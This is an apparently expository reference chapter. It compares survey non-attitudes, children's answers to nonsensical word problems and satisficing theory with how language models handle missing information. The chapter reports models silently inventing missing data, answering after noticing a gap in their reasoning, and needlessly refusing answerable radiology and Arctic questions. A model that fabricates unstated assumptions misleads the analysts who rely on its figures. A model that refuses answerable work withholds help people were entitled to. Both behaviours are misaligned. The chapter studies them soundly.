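The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many people who answer political survey questions have no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the evidence, which came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlation between people's answers in one interview and the next was only 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Converse did not think people had changed their minds, because the totals for each side barely moved and answers four years apart typically agreed as well as answers two years apart.

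Converse proposed instead that some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else picks a side at random. Suppose 1,000 people can agree or disagree with a statement, and only 400 have an opinion. Between the first and second interviews, about 300 of the other 600 will switch sides by chance. The remaining 700 look consistent, but 300 of them were guessing too. At the third interview, the 300 switchers should split evenly, while about 550 of the 700 should repeat their answer. For a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, this model predicted the observed correlations almost perfectly. On other questions the fit was close, but there were signs that a few people had changed their minds.

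Other researchers reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions. Achen, for example, concluded in 1975 that people had stable opinions that the survey measured badly. Smith thinks sharply dividing real opinions from random answers is too simple, but still finds substantial support for hidden non-attitudes, where people answer without having an opinion. In a 1956 study in Illinois, between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion on it anyway.

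### Opinions on laws that do not exist

When a survey asks about a real policy, it is hard to tell a weak opinion from no opinion. George Bishop, Robert Oldendick, Alfred Tuchfarber and Stephen Bennett avoided this problem by inventing a law. When their interviewers told people in the Cincinnati area that "some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed" (as quoted in Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*) and asked whether they agreed or disagreed, one third took a side.

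The researchers, who published the results in 1980, used a split ballot, randomly dividing their sample and giving each part a different version of the question. Any differences in the answers beyond chance therefore had to come from the wording. When the interviewer first asked people whether they had an opinion, about 10% still gave one, according to Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection*. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick returned to the subject in 1986 with *Opinions on Fictitious Issues: The Pressure to Answer Survey Questions*.

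Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found much the same when they asked about real laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. In national samples, 31% of people gave an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, and 26% gave one on a 1979 bill about monetary control.

About two thirds of people declined to answer, even though the basic question did not offer that choice. In TrustDABench, the best model at refusing, GPT-5.5, failed to give a valid refusal on about two thirds of the tasks. The comparison is loose because a survey respondent only has to say "don't know", while TrustDABench also requires a model to give the right reason.

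Smith gives three common reasons why people answer such questions:

- They confuse the invented thing with a real one, which seems to be rare.
- They guess what the thing must be from clues in the question, then apply their general views to it.
- They have no idea what the question means and pick an answer to avoid admitting it.

Many people seem to have guessed what the monetary control bill was about. They favoured fighting inflation and thought the bill would do that, so they supported it. Their reasoning was sound, but the bill was about bank regulation.

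A British poll about an invented law shows how systematic such guesses can be. Jones reports in the *Spectator* that 12% of Labour voters supported repealing the law and 11% opposed it. When the question mentioned that the Conservatives wanted repeal, 10% supported it and 24% opposed it, a shift that random guessing would not produce.

In TrustDABench, Gemini 3 Pro similarly guessed the contents of a missing "Total Score" column from a clue in the task. Both Gemini and the supporters of the monetary control bill put some effort into an interpretation but did not check it.

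### The age of the captain

In 1980, a mathematics education institute in Grenoble asked first- and second-graders how old the captain is of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of the children answered 36 or some other number calculated from the two. Later research found that such answers are most common around third and fourth grade, so the first years of school may strengthen the habit.

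The captain problem has a visible gap, because anyone who looks for the captain's age will see that it is missing. Strohmaier and colleagues also discuss a problem with a trap that is harder to notice. Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 metres long, and the reader has to work out how many one-metre planks he can cut from them. Four times 2.5 is 10, but each plank yields only two whole pieces, so the answer is 8. The text contains every number the reader needs but no warning that multiplying them is wrong. To avoid the mistake, a reader has to think about how planks are cut, much as a reader of file (d) has to think about how surveys work.

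The usual explanation is that the children in Grenoble were thinking, and were responding sensibly to a classroom where every problem has an answer and the numbers in the text are the ones to use. Researchers call this the suspension of sense-making. A pupil can know that goats have nothing to do with the captain's age and still believe that the teacher wants a number.

Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss (2018), in *I added the numbers, it's math!*, varied the setting. They gave 48 third- and fourth-graders in Berlin five ordinary problems and five nonsensical ones of the captain kind, half in a mathematics class and half in a language class. Pupils in the mathematics class calculated an answer to an average of 2.87 of the five nonsensical problems, compared with 2.33 in the language class. With so few pupils, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers had also told both classes not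 to leave any question blank, which may have mattered more than the subject of the lesson.

The interviews afterwards support both explanations. One girl had followed what she took to be the rules. She said she had written a number because it was a maths test "and we have to answer every question". Another pupil had not made the effort to think about the question before adding the numbers, but noticed what was wrong as soon as the researcher read it aloud. The researchers could not have distinguished these two cases using the answer sheets alone.

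One pupil reasoned that two boys with 150 and 23 friends would sing zero songs at their party, because the problem "doesn't say about songs". In TrustDABench, Qwen3.6 27B likewise found a gap and treated it as zero, answering "0" to a question that needed a missing staff list.

### Closed and open nonsense

In a 1980 study, Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked young children questions with no sensible answer, such as whether milk is bigger than water. According to *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001), the children tried to answer without asking what the questions meant or showing any uncertainty.

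Whether children answered a nonsensical question depended largely on its form. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, asked children aged five to eight sensible and nonsensical questions. Half of each kind were closed, needing only a yes or no, and half were open. Most children answered the closed nonsensical questions, but when the nonsensical question was open, such as what feet have for breakfast, most said they didn't know.

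A child can answer a closed question by picking one of the options it offers. An open question requires the child to invent an answer, so it is easier to say "I don't know". Not all answers to closed questions are mistakes, though. A child who says no when asked whether a jumper is angrier than a tree may mean that jumpers don't get angry, which is a reasonable answer to a nonsensical question.

A request for a percentage looks like an open question, but it works more like a closed one when the model has a satisfaction column, because the model can readily calculate an answer. TRAPSBench's designers also suspected models of guessing more on yes-or-no questions with a likely answer, which parallels the children's behavior.

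Children's beliefs about what the adult knows also seem to affect their answers. In a later piece in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, one of the researchers recalled that people were more likely to admit not knowing something about an event when they believed the interviewer did not know what had happened either. This belief did not change their memory of the event or the difficulty of the question. A teacher or an examiner normally does know the answer, so a pupil can reasonably infer that there is one.

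### Krosnick's theory of satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991), Krosnick applied the idea to people answering surveys. The theory builds on an account of answering as a series of steps, which Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, had set out for questions about attitudes. For someone answering the customer survey question from file (b), the steps would be:

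1. Interpret the question. It asks about all customers, not only those who replied.
2. Retrieve what bears on it, which includes the satisfaction column and anything the reader knows about who replies to surveys.
3. Form a judgement about whether the 400 replies can stand for all 1,000 customers.
4. Report the judgement as a figure, a range or a statement that the file cannot settle the matter.

In weak satisficing, a person goes through every step carelessly and takes the first acceptable answer. Someone might read "customers" as "rows with an answer", calculate 80%, find it plausible and stop. In strong satisficing, a person skips retrieval and judgement and picks whatever will look reasonable. For example, someone might answer "Most customers are satisfied" without opening the file. The mirage replies, in which models described images that nobody had attached, look like the strong form,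 although there was no image to retrieve anything from.

According to Krosnick, satisficing becomes more likely as the question gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase. Confusing wording and a rushed interviewer, for example, make a question harder. Ability includes practice in thinking about the subject. Motivation depends on whether the subject matters to the respondent and whether the survey seems worthwhile, and it tends to fall during a long interview.

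Studies of invented and obscure laws only partly support this view. In the American surveys, people with less education gave more opinions, as the theory would predict if education is a rough measure of ability. But Smith's *Educated Don't Knows* shows that the difference nearly disappeared when the question offered a no-opinion option. Stronger pressure on less educated people to hide ignorance seems to explain this better than lower ability does.

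*Fictitious Issues Revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) did not find the American pattern in Britain. *Fictitious Knowledge* (2009), a blog post about the study, notes that people more interested in politics gave more opinions on things that did not exist. Low motivation does not easily explain this. Perhaps people who think of themselves as interested feel they ought to have a view, or perhaps they have more general opinions to build one from.

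Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind first. On this view, a person can answer in good faith, without being lazy, and still give a different answer next month.

Krosnick's list of shortcuts also includes saying "don't know" instead of working out an opinion. The same lack of effort can therefore lead one person to invent an answer and another to decline, so it is hard to test the theory by counting refusals.

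### What people know, and whether they think it will do

In *To Answer or Not to Answer* (2002), Paul Beatty and Douglas Herrmann divide the decision whether to answer into three parts: what the person knows, whether the person judges that knowledge adequate for the question, and what the person wants to convey.

Their framework has four states of knowledge. The examples below apply them to the customer survey.

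| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The answer comes at once | The number of rows, when the file's first line gives it |
| Accessible | The answer takes some effort or a prompt | The share satisfied among those who replied |
| Generatable | The person does not know but can estimate | The share satisfied among all customers, from file (b) |
| Inestimable | There is no real basis for an estimate | The same share, from file (a) |

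Whether respondents judge that they know enough to answer then depends on how precise an answer the question seems to require. A respondent asked for last year's medical spending may think a rough guess is fine, or may say "don't know" because the interviewer seems to want an exact sum. The third part is motive, since people may withhold an answer they know because it is embarrassing, or give one they don't know to seem well informed.

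A person may mistakenly decline to answer despite knowing enough, or answer without knowing enough. Pupils who add sheep and goats to get the captain's age make the second mistake, but the framework doesn't identify the cause. They may not have noticed that the age was missing, they may have noticed and assumed that any number would do, or they may have wanted to look as though they could do the sum.

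An invisible gap causes trouble at the start of this process. In file (d), the share of all customers who are satisfied is generatable at best, but it looks accessible because it seems to require only a division. Even a reader who has high standards and doesn't want to impress anyone can answer 80%, because nothing has made them doubt what the file contains.

Language models may have a counterpart to the judgement of adequacy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models multiple-choice questions with the freedom to abstain, and relates each decision to the model's confidence and the difficulty of the question. It then calculates the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. Leaving out difficulty, the relationship has this form:

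log(chance of abstaining ÷ chance of answering) = a − b × confidence

The model is equally likely to abstain or answer when its confidence is a ÷ b. If a is 6 and b is 10 (numbers chosen only for illustration), this happens at 60% confidence. With the confidence levels from the scoring example, the model would abstain about 95% of the time on file (b), where it is 30% confident, and about 5% of the time on file (d), where it is 90% confident. As with a stated penalty, a higher standard of adequacy would do little to increase abstention on file (d) unless it also made the model doubt the file.

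### Do models satisfice?

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, proposes a parallel between satisficing and the answers of language models. Li compares people who favour the first option on a list, or who contradict themselves when a question is reversed, with models that do the same. To detect these behaviours, Li borrowed three checks from survey design: shuffling the answers, shuffling their labels and positions, and asking what is *not* the case.

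Li applied the checks to three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, that sorted 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Depending on the model and the check, 5% to 25% of the labels changed, and the larger models were more stable. In the rarer categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable. A label can therefore be correct by luck, just as a non-attitude can happen to match a respondent's previous answer.

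These results show that models' answers, like those of careless respondents, can depend on the order of the options, but the cause may be different. Li limited each model's reply to a single token, so no model could vary how long it reasoned before answering. Li also points out that a transformer reads the options in order, so earlier options can affect how it processes later ones. That would make answers depend on order even in a system to which the concept of effort doesn't apply. Because the models had to pick one of the options, the experiment provides little evidence about abstention.

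Strohmaier and colleagues' study is more relevant to gaps, because they gave the captain problem and similar problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They submitted 287 word problems five times each, told the models only that they were solving a mathematical word problem, and graded the replies by hand. The set included 27 nonsensical problems, which lacked necessary information or described something impossible.

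Across the five models, about a third of the replies to nonsensical problems declined to answer. Most of these refusals were on problems like the captain's age, where the question plainly had nothing to do with the numbers. The models more often answered the subtler problems. OpenAI's o3 solved 29% of the nonsensical problems as if nothing were wrong. GPT-4.1 worked out that a girl had −3 peaches, "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math", a reply similar to those of the pupils in Berlin. None of the five is a current model. The captain problem is also famous enough that it may have been in the training data, which may explain part of the difference between the results on obvious and subtle nonsense.

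Strohmaier and colleagues argue that models translate text directly into calculations without picturing the situation, as pupils do when they take a shortcut. Their own results are some evidence against the strong version of this claim, since o3 took real-world knowledge into account in 85% of its replies to problems where it changes the answer, such as the one about planks.

Their second explanation, which concerns training, seems more convincing. In the most popular collections of word problems, nearly every problem has a single numerical answer, and very few examples reward questioning the problem. Earlier AI systems could solve 60% to 80% of the problems in two such collections even after researchers deleted the question. A system that learns from this material gains little from checking whether a problem makes sense. Pupils learn much the same thing in class, but they can also work out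 what the teacher expects. A model could acquire the habit of not checking from training alone, so this explanation is close to the scoring view.

Krosnick's description of where respondents stop working is the part of his theory that carries over best to AI models. A data-analysis agent behaves like a weak satisficer when it takes the number from the first script that finishes without an error, checks that it looks plausible and reports it. Most agents in CausalGame behaved similarly, testing only one or two settings of some component before submitting a drone. The remedy that worked for the AI judges of clinical notes also fits the theory, because making a judge go through a list of facts one at a time helps prevent it from skipping steps.

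Ability and difficulty also have fairly direct counterparts in the strength of the model and the demands of the task. Motivation has a less clear counterpart, probably the effort setting. If models guess because they have done too little work, a higher setting should make them guess less. But GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed often at maximum effort, and the effect of reasoning in TRAPSBench varied from model to model. A model can use extra reasoning to construct an answer as easily as to question the data. Survey respondents can also misdirect their effort, but Krosnick's theory gives no reason to expect this.

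Fatigue has no obvious counterpart in models. Strohmaier and colleagues sent every problem as a separate request, so earlier questions could not have tired the models, yet they still answered nonsensical problems. There is also no good reason to think that models are embarrassed to admit ignorance, but training could produce the same behaviour if the people who rate replies prefer confident ones. Beatty and Herrmann's third part, what the respondent wishes to convey, would then correspond to what training has taught the model about what a good reply looks like.

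The setting seems to matter for models as it does for pupils. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained far more often with the sentence in TRAPSBench's guided prompt that allowed "I don't know", even though that sentence made the videos no easier to interpret. The sentence changed which replies were acceptable, and an effort-based explanation has trouble accounting for why such a small change had such a large effect.

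If models were simply saving effort, they should decline constantly, because "I can't tell from this file" is far shorter than an analysis. They may answer partly because a justified refusal also takes work. To name the right problem, a model has to check which columns exist, whether the values are complete and where the rows came from, while it can start a calculation immediately. Training that discourages lazy refusals would also leave a quick calculation as the easiest reply likely to be accepted.

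On the satisficing view, a gap should stop a model when it blocks the easy way to get an answer. A missing file does that and a few blank cells usually do not, which fits the order of the refusal rates in TrustDABench. Deleted rows block nothing, so models should rarely refuse to answer from file (d). The same prediction follows from the view that an absence gives a model nothing to notice, so the two views are hard to tell apart so far. One test would be to ask a model, in a separate conversation, who usually replies to customer surveys. If the model explains the problem correctly there but still answers 80% when it gets file (d), it has the knowledge and did not use it. If an instruction to consider where the rows came from then changes its answer, an unfinished search would be a better explanation than a lack of knowledge.

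## The view that answering is often right

Answering despite an invisible gap may often be right, although the other explanations all treat it as a mistake and look for its cause. Almost every dataset leaves out some cases, such as patients who never saw a doctor, without recording the omission. A model cannot tell whether a file that looks complete really is, so if it abstained whenever hidden selection was possible, it would answer almost nothing. In the scoring example, ten of the 100 files had hidden selection, and a model that answered every time was right on 90. Abstaining on all 100 would prevent ten errors but lose 90 correct answers.

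Selection can also distort one statistic while hardly affecting another. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that people with very low and very high earnings are the least likely to report them. Missing low earners raise the average and missing high earners lower it, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but together they make earnings look more equal than they are. An analyst could reasonably use such data to estimate average earnings but refuse to use them to estimate inequality.

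### Three ways to answer without the missing replies

Statisticians seldom respond to missing data by refusing to answer. They usually answer under a stated assumption, give bounds, or carry out a sensitivity analysis, which reports how far the result moves as the assumption changes. For the 1,000 customers, of whom 320 replied "yes" and 80 replied "no", the three answers could be:

- **Stated assumption:** if the customers who did not reply are as satisfied as those who did, 80% of all customers are satisfied.
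- **Bounds:** between 32% and 92% are satisfied, whatever the other 600 think.
- **Sensitivity analysis:** 80% are satisfied if both groups are equally likely to reply, 67% if satisfied customers are twice as likely to reply, and 50% if they are four times as likely.

The last answer needs only a short calculation. Suppose satisfied customers are k times as likely to reply as unsatisfied ones. Each "no" in the file then represents k times as many customers as each "yes", so:

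share satisfied = 320 ÷ (320 + 80 × k)

| k | Satisfied who reply | Unsatisfied who reply | Share of all customers satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 72% | 89% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 48% | 24% | 67% |
| 3 | 56% | 19% | 57% |
| 4 | 64% | 16% | 50% |
| 8.5 | 100% | 12% | 32% |

The estimate falls as unsatisfied customers become less likely to reply. In the last row every satisfied customer has replied, so k can go no higher and the estimate equals the lower bound. The table also shows what would overturn a conclusion. Most customers are satisfied unless satisfied customers are at least four times as likely to reply as unsatisfied ones, and someone who knows the firm may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

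The formula does not use the number of invitations, so it also works for file (d), which has 400 complete rows and no note. Bounds are almost useless without that number. A model that infers that file (d) may have a gap can still show how the answer depends on who replied.

An analyst can also assume that the silent customers' satisfaction rate is d percentage points lower than that of the customers who replied, which makes the overall rate 80 − 0.6 × d. A difference of 20 points gives 68%, and a difference of 50 points gives 50%. Statisticians call this a pattern-mixture model. A selection model, such as the one using k, describes how the chance of replying depends on the customer's opinion. Both models require an assumption that the analyst cannot check against the file.

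### Answer or abstain is a forced choice

Survey researchers call a question "forced choice" if it has no "I don't know" option. A test that sorts every reply into "answered" or "abstained" also forces a choice, because it has no category for an answer that depends on a stated assumption.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, used a particularly strict version. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic, each with four substantive options and a fifth, "I abstain from answering". In a second version of each question, they replaced the correct option with a wrong one. The question still had an answer, but it was no longer among the options, so even a model that knew the answer could only abstain.

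Free-text replies can contain more, but a grader still has to classify them. Suppose a model is given file (b), which has 600 blanks, and replies, "600 customers gave no rating. Assuming they are like the 400 who did, 80% of customers are satisfied." Shi and colleagues would give this half credit in TrustDABench.

Several other graders use a prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote for AbstentionBench, or an adaptation of it. With the original prompt, a judge model gives a yes-or-no verdict based on a list of signs of abstention, such as high uncertainty or pointing out problems with the question. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added "making assumptions" to that list. The versions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues,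 2026) do not include that sign.

Li and colleagues also had three people check their automatic detector, and these annotators followed a stricter rule: a concrete answer counts as answering even if the reasoning around it contains hedges. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in several languages, counts only explicit refusals that give no substantive information. The same reply would therefore get these verdicts:

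| Grader | Verdict on the reply with a stated assumption |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Partial refusal, 0.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, judge prompt | Abstention |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, judge prompt | Probably abstention, if the judge considers the caveat sufficient |
| Li and colleagues, human annotators | Answer |
| *HealMed* | Answer |

The difference is large enough to affect results. On 100 replies, the detector that Li and colleagues used found 43 abstentions, while the majority of the annotators found 33. The two disagreed on 16 replies, and in 13 of those only the detector saw an abstention. Most of these errors arose because the judge gave too much weight to hedging before a definite answer. (The researchers chose the sample to include many errors of both kinds, so the detector is probably more accurate on ordinary replies.)

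A grader could instead score separately whether a reply identifies the gap, whether it states an assumption, and whether the figure follows from that assumption. *Abstain-R1* (2026) partly does this by also grading the clarification that a model gives after it refuses.

### When models refuse questions that have answers

A model that abstains more can also decline questions that have an answer. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 models on 614 questions that physicians had written without seeing the reports meant to answer them. The reports did not answer 154 of the questions. The models declined between 5.7% and 20.2% of the answerable questions and answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the unanswerable ones. A clinician who gets a needless refusal has to go back and read the full report.

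Sinha and McDonald then added an example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already contained two answerable ones. Across the 13 models, this removed 73 false answers and introduced 18 new ones. It also removed 272 answers to answerable questions, and about three quarters of those answers had been reasonably good. By their count, the models lost about three good answers for each false answer removed. Subtracting the 18 new false answers from the 73 brings the ratio closer to four to one.

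This is partly because answerable questions outnumbered unanswerable ones three to one. The ratio would be more favourable with more unanswerable questions. Sinha and McDonald also tried only one such example, so another might work better.

Over-abstention was much more common in the Arctic test. When the correct option was available, abstention ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for a model listed as ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct option raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. Most abstentions therefore reflected a model's general caution rather than the absence of a correct option.

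The rates that Wilcox and colleagues report also allow a rough estimate of what was lost through caution. These are the approximate results per 100 questions when the correct option was available.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 58 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 56 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 45 | 19 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63 | 34 | 3 |

Astra gives 24 fewer correct answers than Sol, but also 39 fewer wrong ones. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point, Astra is the better choice, with a net score of 31 against 16. Sol may be more useful to someone who can easily check each answer. Wilcox and colleagues call every abstention in this condition false, but abstaining is honest when a model lacks the answer. No expert reviewed the questions, so some of the options marked correct may be wrong.

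Models refuse much less often when they aren't offered refusal as an option. *HealMed* found that none of four models explicitly refused in more than 0.44% of replies to open-ended medical questions. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that the models they tested in 2025 rarely abstained when they should have answered. Some prompts and formats do make models abstain too often, but there is little sign of this in ordinary use. None of these tests used data files with hidden selection, where over-abstention could be more or less common.

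Some methods may reduce false answers without losing many good ones. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered. With no examples in the prompt, this cut the rate of false answers by four percentage points and raised the rate of needless refusals by only one. The method would probably not help with file (d), because all 13 models will answer 80% if none of them detects the gap.

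### A silent answer states no assumption

The statistician's defence of answering depends on stating the assumption. An analyst who is told "80%, if the silent customers are like the others" can check or reject that assumption, which a bare "80%" leaves out.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes this kind of error as answering a different question from the one the user asked. If the model states its assumption, the analyst can see how a figure for the customers who replied relates to the question about all customers.

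In practice, models often do not state the assumption. About three quarters of the TrustDABench failures that Shi and colleagues inspected were silent. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled in omitted facts 41.1% of the time. Answering may often be right, but this does not justify most of the answers that models give when information is missing.

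If a model added "these data may be subject to selection bias" to every figure, readers would soon learn to skip the warning, and it would not show them that the bias is a greater concern in a customer survey than in a payroll. It would be more useful for the model to state who is probably missing and whether their absence would raise or lower the result.

### When a possible gap deserves a mention

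A model therefore needs some way to decide which possible gaps to mention. The following test is this reference's own proposal and does not come from the works cited. Mention a gap if:

p × d > m

Here p is the chance that cases are missing in a way that affects the question, d is how far the answer would move if they were, and m is the smallest expected change the user would care about.

Suppose the user cares about an expected change of one percentage point or more. For file (d), p might be 0.9, because few surveys get a reply from everyone. If satisfied customers are twice as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, the answer falls from 80% to 67%, so d is 13 points. The expected change is the product of p and d, about 12 points, so the model should mention the gap. If the file is instead a company's payroll and the question is what share of staff work full time, p might be 0.05 and d might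 be 2 points. The product is then 0.1 points, so the model can simply answer.

When a visible gap affects the question, p is 1, because the reader can see that something is missing. A model should therefore mention visible gaps more often than invisible ones, even if it understood both perfectly. This justifies some difference between the two, but it doesn't justify silence about file (d), because with d at 13 points and m at 1, the gap is worth mentioning whenever p is above about 0.08.

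Whether a caveat is enough depends on the decision. Suppose a manager will get a bonus if at least 70% of customers are satisfied. True satisfaction falls below 70% if satisfied customers are more than about 1.7 times as likely to reply as unsatisfied ones, which is quite plausible. The model should then lead with the range of results, or ask how many customers the firm invited, instead of giving 80% with a caveat. If the question is only whether most customers are satisfied, the answer is still yes until the ratio reaches four, so 80% with a stated assumption may be good enough.

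The values of p and d are judgements, and careful analysts could disagree about them. The test also doesn't help a model that never considers who replied, because that model will in effect set p to zero and answer. But a benchmark designer who starts from complete data can measure d directly, and could then penalise silence only where d is large enough to matter, leaving models free to answer the rest.

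## Do models notice the gaps they answer through?

A model that answers "80% of customers are satisfied" may never have considered the customers who didn't respond, or it may have considered them but not mentioned them. The final answer rarely shows which, since most of the TrustDABench failures were silent. Researchers have therefore asked models about the gap directly, read their written reasoning, and examined their internal activations.

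### Asking about the flaw directly

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired images with 654 requests that look reasonable but do not fit the picture. Some requests mentioned an object that was missing, or could refer to several objects. Others involved a web page that contradicted itself, for example by naming one lipstick brand in the title and another in the specifications. Other requests were impossible or dangerous.

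The researchers first gave each model the image and the request, and scored whether the reply raised the problem. They then replaced the request with a yes-or-no question about that type of problem, such as whether the object was in the scene. The table shows the percentage of correct replies for two of the six models.

| Problem | Items | o3, no hint | o3, asked directly | GPT-4o, no hint | GPT-4o, asked directly |
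|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 142 | 28.2 | 96.5 | 44.4 | 90.1 |
| Ambiguous reference | 82 | 37.8 | 97.6 | 37.0 | 95.1 |
| Contradiction | 272 | 25.4 | 75.4 | 32.4 | 28.7 |
| Impossible request | 158 | 41.8 | 78.5 | 31.6 | 89.8 |
| All | 654 | 31.5 | 83.5 | 35.4 | 65.1 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary skills but often suppress them to comply with the user. o3's improvement when asked directly shows that it can usually check for a problem once someone names it. But it doesn't show that o3 had already checked when it answered the original request, because the direct question prompts it to look.

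Yes-or-no questions are also easier to get right by luck. If o3 guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the answer, it would have needed to identify about 67% of the answers to score 83.5%. That 67% is still twice its score without a hint.

A more serious problem is that every item had a flaw, so the correct answer was the same throughout each category. It was always "no" for missing objects and always "yes" for contradictions. A model could therefore score high in one category just by favoring one answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% on missing objects and 3% on contradictions, apparently because it said "no" to about 90% of all the questions. o3 did well in categories with opposite answers, so favoring one answer cannot explain its results. But the test included no items without flaws, so it can't show how often o3 would have reported a problem that wasn't there.

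In another experiment, the researchers told the models to be cautious and to question requests where necessary, without naming any type of flaw. This raised o3's score by about 15 percentage points, while the direct question raised it by 52. The difference of roughly 37 points seems to come from naming the problem and from the easier format, though the two kinds of score are not strictly comparable.

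When required to ask the user a clarifying question, o3 and GPT-4o scored above 94% and 96%, so they could find the problem when they had to ask about something. However, every item required a question, so this test does not measure how many needless questions they would ask about ordinary requests.

Asking a model directly would be less useful for file (d) of the customer survey. A model can check a picture for an object, but it can't tell from the file whether anyone is missing, so the best answer would be "probably".

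### Doubts in the reasoning that the answer leaves out

Written reasoning can show whether a model raised a problem without being asked. Yan and colleagues had models write their reasoning and answer in separate sections, and scored each. GPT-4o identified the problem in 40.9% of its reasoning sections but only 17.7% of its answers. The difference was smaller for o3, at 14.5 points, and almost zero for the four open models.

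Some of GPT-4o's difference may come from the format. Its ordinary replies, which had no separate sections, raised the problem 35.4% of the time. The new format therefore hardly changed how often the model identified problems, but it gave the model a place outside the answer to mention them.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, made this comparison on questions with a necessary fact missing. (They are not the group behind RADAR.) A judge model read each reasoning trace and recorded whether it recognised that something was missing or ambiguous. The researchers then calculated three figures:

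- detection rate = traces that recognise the gap ÷ all unanswerable questions
- abstention rate = final answers that abstain ÷ all unanswerable questions
- abstention after detection = abstention rate ÷ detection rate

The third formula assumes that every model that abstained had also detected the gap. Annotators confirmed this in all 200 abstentions that they checked.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected 45.3% of the gaps but abstained on only 18.6% of the questions, so it acted on about two in five detections. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Subtracting the abstention rate from the detection rate separates the failures where a model recognised the gap and answered anyway from those where it missed the gap. The table also shows results after training with a method called Judge-Then-Solve.

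| Out of 100 unanswerable questions | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap not recognised in the reasoning | 54.7 | 11.3 | 47.1 | 27.1 |
| Gap recognised, question answered anyway | 26.7 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 0.5 |
| Abstained | 18.6 | 88.5 | 21.1 | 72.4 |

Both explanations have support, but failure to recognise the gap accounts for more of the errors (about two thirds for DeepSeek and 60% for Qwen), even though the gaps were visible. A trace may leave out things that affected the answer, so the models may have detected some of the gaps that the judge counted as unrecognised.

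Judge-Then-Solve makes a model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to answer. The model checks the information it has for gaps and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must abstain. Gu and colleagues first trained the models on 1,091 examples of this format. They then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the final reply, correct answers to answerable questions, and abstention on unanswerable ones.

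The method almost eliminated cases in which a model recognised a gap and answered anyway, partly because its format forbids continuing after an "unanswerable" verdict. But the share of answerable questions answered correctly fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

Detection improved less consistently. A prompt telling Qwen to check for missing information before answering raised its detection rate to 72.8%, and training raised it to 72.9%. Qwen therefore benefited more from training than from prompting almost entirely because training made it better at acting on the gaps it detected. It still got 27 of every 100 questions wrong, nearly all of them cases where it detected no gap, and a rule about what to do after detection cannot help with those.

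### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs that models recognize a problem as unanswerable before they give a final answer. They gave 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some problems were missing a necessary condition, some had an ambiguous or unrealistic condition, and some contained no question. In one problem, the model must evaluate an expression containing ⊗, an invented operation whose definition has been deleted. In the response shown in the paper, a model assumes that ⊗ means addition and answers 0.

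The prompt told models to use only the information given and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but they abstained correctly on only 18% to 52% of the problems. In 17% to 29% of the replies, they invented the missing information. In another 31% to 54%, they kept reasoning until they reached the length limit, sometimes after recognising that the problem could not be solved.

The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. Among attempts that would have run out of space, 53% to 85% gave a correct "I don't know" at one of these points. Only 19% to 47% of the attempts that would have ended in an invented answer did the same, so most of them did not abstain even when interrupted.

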